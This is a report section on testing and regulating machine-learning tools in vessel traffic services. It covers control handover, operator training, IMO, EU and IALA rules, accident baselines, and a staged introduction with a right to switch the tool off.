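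**A clear display of who has control** is the remedy that best fits *Manawanui*, and it would be most useful when somebody tries to act. If the officer's console had responded to the controls with "autopilot on, controls inactive", he would have seen the message when he needed it. Alternatively, a firm movement of the controls could switch the autopilot off, as braking does with a car's cruise control. Somebody could then switch it off by accident, so the console would have to signal that change too.

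In a VTS, the equivalent is to label every alert with its owner. A label such as "Assistant called at 03:12, no reply, now with operator" shows the operator who has done what and who should act next. The software should keep the alert open until a person accepts it. This takes little effort and would also help when two operators share a watch. It won't help if the label is wrong, for example because a remote centre has taken control of a ship without telling the VTS.

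*Manawanui*'s officer had steered by hand a few minutes earlier. Practice without the tool is a good defence against loss of skill, but he needed practice in recognising that he was not in control. Exercises should therefore include the changeover itself. In a VTS simulator, the instructor could stop the assistant, unannounced, halfway through dealing with a ship. The operator would have to find out which messages the assistant had sent, what the ship had answered and what remained to be done. The instructor could also have a second operator take over and see whether the newcomer checks the explanation or simply accepts it. A short card with "check who has control" as its first line could help, provided that operators use it often enough to remember it under stress.

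Tasks that keep operators engaged may help on long, quiet watches. An operator could predict where a ship will be in ten minutes before looking at the software's forecast, or check a few pairs of ships by hand every half hour. This would keep the operator aware of current traffic, with less to work out when an alert sounds. The benefit still needs testing, and a badly chosen task could distract the operator.

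The officer on *Manawanui* was turning the ship every few minutes and managing a survey, so boredom was not the problem. The supervisor's question about drills also engaged him, and he told the Court that a question from the supervisor had distracted him. A task meant to keep a VTS operator engaged should therefore be about the ships on the screen, and the operator should be free to drop it at once when traffic gets busy.

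## Rules and acceptance tests for learned tools ashore

The safeguards described so far are optional for a traffic centre. No international rule appears to require an authority to test a learned tool before its operators use it, and the rules governments are now preparing are mainly for ships. The evidence here comes largely from official documents, which are reliable records of what the rule-makers decided but can't show whether a rule would prevent accidents.

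### The EU's proposal

The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) contains a draft proposal from the Commission and the 27 EU member states that the IMO write performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment. A performance standard sets out what a type of equipment must be able to do before an administration approves it.

The Commission names the risks of distribution shift (such as extreme weather and unfamiliar ship designs), degraded sensors, flawed training data, over-reliance on the system, and crews ignoring valid warnings. Crews also need training to recognise when the system is behaving oddly. The Commission describes these risks in general terms and cites no accident caused by such a system.

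The standards would cover five areas. The last column of this table is an inference about what each would mean in a VTS, which the Commission does not discuss:

| Area | What the Commission wants | Equivalent in a VTS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A structured process for dealing with risks | A list of what could go wrong if the tool misses a ship, and who would notice |
| Data quality and governance | Suitable, reliable data under proper control | A record of which waters and months the training tracks came from |
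| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliable operation in normal and reasonably foreseeable conditions, despite faults or attacks | Tests with AIS or radar missing |
| Human oversight and transparency | People who can understand the system, monitor it and step in | A display of missing inputs, and a way to turn the tool off |
| Traceability and documentation | Enough records to reconstruct key events | A log of every alert and of the model version that raised it |

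Paragraph 16 limits the proposal to "shipborne bridge and radio installations" that the SOLAS treaty requires. An AI function that warns of a departure from the planned route would come under the standards if it ran in a ship's electronic chart system, but not if it ran on a VTS console. Even on ships, the standards would apply only to AI with a safety function, meaning AI whose failure could endanger people, property or the marine environment.

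To work ashore, the proposal would have to drop the word "shipborne" and also require a local test of each VTS tool, whatever certificate the tool came with. The Commission relies on type approval, in which an administration approves a design once and the manufacturer can then sell it for many ships. That suits a radar, which works in much the same way everywhere. But a movement detector's performance depends on local traffic. The hospitals that used the same sepsis model had a similar problem, and needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

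### What the IMO decided

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee met from 13 to 22 May 2026. The Commission had drafted its text as a formal request for new work, but IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) lists no such request among those the committee considered. Instead, Austria and other governments submitted a paper under "any other business", arguing that performance standards for AI in marine equipment were urgent.

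Delegations disagreed about timing and scope. One view was that the issue mattered but that it was too early to propose new work at the next meeting. Another was that fleets and shore-based technology companies already use AI widely, so the work should cover the whole chain and take account of coastal and port states' concerns.

The committee noted the paper and invited governments to work with its sponsors on a proposal to a future session for a non-mandatory instrument on AI in "safety-critical equipment". That phrase could include equipment ashore, but the committee made no commitment either way. The International Maritime Rescue Federation's *IMO Briefing Paper* warns members that the issue may affect the shore-based systems of rescue coordination centres.

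The committee has not met since and has tentatively scheduled its next session for 14 to 18 December 2026. The Commission's document is dated 29 July, but its text refers to a February deadline for the May meeting, so the July date is weak evidence of a new attempt.

The Commission's timetable has already slipped. It was based on approval in May 2026, followed by work at the navigation sub-committee's 2027 and 2028 sessions. If the committee takes up a proposal in June 2027, that work will probably move to the 2028 and 2029 sessions.

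At the same meeting, the committee declined for now to revise the guidelines on how crews use AIS. The aim of making AIS information more reliable had general support, but delegations had comments on the proposal and the committee asked for a new version. Better AIS data would help every learned tool ashore that uses them, regulated or not.

### What applies to a VTS or AtoN authority

A VTS authority works under SOLAS, the IMO's guidelines and its own national law, with IALA supplying the technical detail. *Vessel Traffic Services: Review of Technology, Training, and Protocols* (Miller, 2020), written for a citizens' council in Alaska, explains that an authority must follow IALA's recommendations and guidelines to claim compliance with the corresponding IALA standard. But Miller found that these documents are generally not prescriptive. They list what an authority should consider, such as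 staffing, without setting the number of people on watch.

IALA's guideline on AI, G1178, introduces the subject. IALA (2022) issued the first edition on 16 December 2022, and its academy's catalogue still listed that edition in August 2026. A revision is under way. According to IALA's *Documents to be approved*, the digital technologies committee approved a revised text in October 2025 and wrote to the other committees about it.

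On 12 March 2026 the VTS Committee replied, in IALA's *Response to the review and update G1178* (2026), that it knew of no AI projects or studies in IALA's field. But operators from two German traffic centres had tried LEAS a year earlier, and Paradip was building what it called an AI-driven VTS. Probably nobody had reported such projects to the committee, which is a problem because authorities would expect to learn from each other's trials through IALA.

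The digital technologies committee had also asked for examples of where AI could bring significant benefits. The VTS Committee replied with a blank template, which it asked the digital technologies committee to fill in. That committee's list of papers from the following meeting includes another request to the VTS Committee for AI use cases, so each committee is still waiting for the other to supply examples.

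The VTS Committee suggested that operators and trainees may need to understand how an AI tool produces its recommendations, the limits of probabilistic models and the importance of human oversight. It also raised the use of AI to assess trainees, for example by judging their radio communication or analysing their decisions in simulator exercises. Such assessment tools need their own checks, because trainees marked down for calling a ship that turned out to be safe would learn to wait before calling.

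IALA's *Producing Requirements for the Core VTS system* (2024), a draft revision of a guideline for authorities buying a system, is closer to an acceptance rule. It advises buyers to ensure the contract allows software updates throughout the system's life. A single failure, such as a broken screen, should degrade the operator's display gradually without making it unusable. The draft also anticipates machine learning for analysing traffic risk and the centre's performance.

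A companion guideline, G1111-9, covers the acceptance of VTS systems. In this series, IALA defines a VTS system as software, hardware, communications and sensors, and explicitly excludes personnel and procedures. This definition suits a purchase contract, but an authority that tests only what it covers can accept a detector that meets its specification and that no operator has time to use.

AtoN authorities are in a better position than VTS authorities because IALA has availability targets for AtoN, and VTS has no comparable target. These targets apply however an authority decides when to send a crew. If a failure predictor causes the authority to miss more failures, availability will eventually fall.

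### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because Annex III lists its use.

For infrastructure, Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention vessel traffic or aids to navigation, so a collision-warning tool in a VTS is not high-risk under that heading. Annex III also lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes in vocational training, so a program that grades a VTS trainee's radio English could be high-risk.

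The Act's product route doesn't apply to a VTS either, because the relevant directive covers equipment on board ships. Even for that equipment the effect is indirect, as the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical specifications.

An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No duty to test a traffic alarm begins on either date, so an authority would gain nothing by postponing its own tests until then.

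### The code for autonomous ships

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

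Between the two versions, governments will collect evidence in an "experience-building phase". In May the working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the committee invited proposals for December. It had also agreed to leave a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction for that phase, so the code's first version came out before the IMO had dealt with such interaction, which is the subject of many of the accidents in this report.

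The code covers remote operation centres as well as ships, so where a government applies it, a shore centre that steers a ship will need to show that it complies. This requirement will not apply to a VTS that watches the same ship and calls the centre by radio.

### No baseline for a new tool

An authority that wants to test a tool properly without waiting for a rule has to decide what the tool should improve, and by how much. In 2016 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) showed that an authority may have little to compare the tool with.

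The NTSB studied the US Coast Guard's 12 traffic centres and found that the Coast Guard had no standard method for measuring their safety performance as a system (news release reproduced in Professional Mariner, *NTSB finds safety gaps in Coast Guard's vessel traffic service*). The centres collected data on traffic, incidents and near misses inconsistently, which made it difficult, and in some cases impossible, to assess statistically whether they were reducing accidents.

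From 2010 to 2014, 18 per cent of reportable collisions, groundings and strikes on fixed objects among vessels of the kinds that must take part in a VTS happened inside a VTS area. Using this figure as a baseline requires knowing how much of those vessels' traffic was in VTS areas. These areas were more dangerous than other waters if they had less than 18 per cent of the traffic, and safer if they had more. The comparison would still be unfair, because authorities set up a VTS where the water is difficult.

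A shared measure matters because one centre has too few accidents to learn much from. If a centre has a accidents a year before it gets a tool and b afterwards, the number of years of records it needs in each period, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Suppose a tool halves accidents at a centre from two a year to one. A single centre would need about 24 years of records before the tool and 24 years after to detect the drop. If 12 such centres counted accidents in the same way and introduced the tool together, they would need about two years of records before and two years after.

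Near misses are more common than accidents, but they are easy to miscount. Suppose 100 occur each year and operators log 60 of them. The centre then installs a tool that cuts the true number to 80 and automatically logs 95 per cent of those, or 76. Logged near misses rise by 27 per cent, although the true number fell by 20 per cent. The authority can avoid this by applying one fixed definition, such as two ships passing within a set distance, to traffic recordings from before and after the installation.

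There has been some progress since 2016. In October 2024, IALA's digital technologies committee approved a paper on essential practices for identifying near misses automatically and sent it to the VTS Committee. Finland's traffic centres publish how often they intervene and how many groundings they believe they prevented. Interventions are a weaker measure than accidents, because an operator who calls more ships records more interventions, but the centres do count them regularly.

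Public evidence that the Coast Guard has adopted a standard measure is hard to find. Miller reviewed its centre in Prince William Sound, Alaska, because of the NTSB study, but could not obtain many details of how it operated, partly for reasons of port security. Her recommendations included repairing the centre's radars and cameras and returning them to service. A learned tool installed there at the time would have been hard to test with all its inputs, let alone with some removed.

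### A staged introduction

An authority can still limit the risk by giving a tool more influence only as evidence about it builds up. None of the sources above legally requires a VTS to take any of these steps. The table separates what IALA recommends, what the EU wants for ships and what only follows from the evidence:

| Step | What the authority does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counts close passes and incidents in a year of its own recordings | Follows from the NTSB study |
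| Silent running | Runs the tool for a season without showing operators its alerts | Follows from the hospital studies |
| Removed inputs | Replays local traffic with AIS, radar or both missing | Follows from GNSS interference; the EU wants proof of robustness on ships |
| Training | Teaches operators how the tool works and where it fails | IALA's VTS Committee suggests that they may need this |
| Alarm limits | Agrees with operators how many alarms are acceptable, then starts live use | Follows from the alarm arithmetic and from Norway's unused alarms |
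| Owner for updates | Names one person who must approve each new version | IALA recommends contracts that allow updates; the named owner follows from the evidence |
| Right to switch off | Lets the watch supervisor turn the tool off at once | Follows from Überlingen and *Manawanui*; the EU wants effective human intervention on ships |

Silent running gives a good estimate of how often a tool raises false alarms, but a poor one of how often it misses dangers. In the hypothetical centre with 400 transits a day, a 90-day run would produce about 720 false alarms but include only about 18 dangerous transits. Even if the tool caught all 18, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 85 per cent. To estimate sensitivity more precisely, the centre would also have to test the tool on simulator exercises and older recordings.

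The centre also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent tool detects a real danger that the operators have missed. If staff read the alerts only the next morning, a ship could run aground while a correct warning went unread. A person outside the control room could follow the most serious alerts live, with permission to warn the operators. Each interruption would slightly compromise the test, but the added safety is worth it.

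Weekly alarm limits work better than daily ones because daily counts vary so much. Eight false alarms a day is 56 a week. If they occur independently, chance alone will push the weekly total above 75 or below 37 only about one week in a hundred. If the rate doubled, the total would almost certainly pass 75 in the first week. A sudden drop below the lower limit may mean that an input has failed or an update has made the tool less sensitive. In practice, alarms come in clusters, for example during a regatta, so a centre should set both limits from its own silent run.

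IALA wants authorities to be able to install updates, partly for cyber security, and a security fix can't wait for another season of silent running. The owner can therefore separate changes to the surrounding software from changes to the model or its thresholds. A security fix could be installed after an overnight replay of a fixed set of recordings, provided that the alerts are unchanged. A retrained model would go back to silent running. In either case, the centre should keep the previous version so that it can revert. The owner should work for the authority, because a supplier has a commercial reason to call an update minor.

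The right to switch off a tool is of little use if the centre can no longer manage without it. If an authority uses a detector to justify removing the second operator from the night watch, the remaining operator will find it very hard to turn the detector off. The authority should keep enough staff to run a watch without the tool, or at least have someone on call who can arrive quickly. The supervisor should also record the reason for each switch-off, since five in a month for the same reason would be more informative to the owner than a satisfaction survey.

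### The case for waiting

There are good reasons not to turn such a list into law yet. Few learned tools are in service in traffic centres, and regulators don't have the false-alarm rates or accident records they would need to set sensible limits. A limit of eight false alarms a day might be too lenient for a small port and impossible to meet in the Singapore Strait.

Early rules can also require things that turn out not to help. The EU wants transparency so that people can judge a system's output, but people in a simple collision task did not manoeuvre more safely when Pharmer and colleagues showed them an aid's confidence. If a law required suppliers to build a confidence display, authorities might think they had dealt with over-reliance.

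Delaying learned tools also has drawbacks. Finnish operators prevented eight possible groundings in a year with timely calls, and earlier warnings from a learned tool might have made those calls easier. If certification is expensive, small ports may keep their old alarms, and only the largest suppliers may afford to compete.

The European Commission answers that manufacturers and certifiers already have to make decisions without common criteria. Some certifiers may refuse to approve AI equipment and others approve it on inconsistent grounds, and a preventable accident could set back the whole technology. This argument is stronger for ships, which cross borders and need equipment that every port accepts, than for a VTS, which stays in one place under one government.

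The objections are much weaker against a duty to keep records. An authority could log each model version, alert, outage and switch-off at little cost, and report them in a common format, as the IMO plans to do with autonomous ships. This would not delay the use of any tool, and after a few years it would give regulators the figures they now lack.
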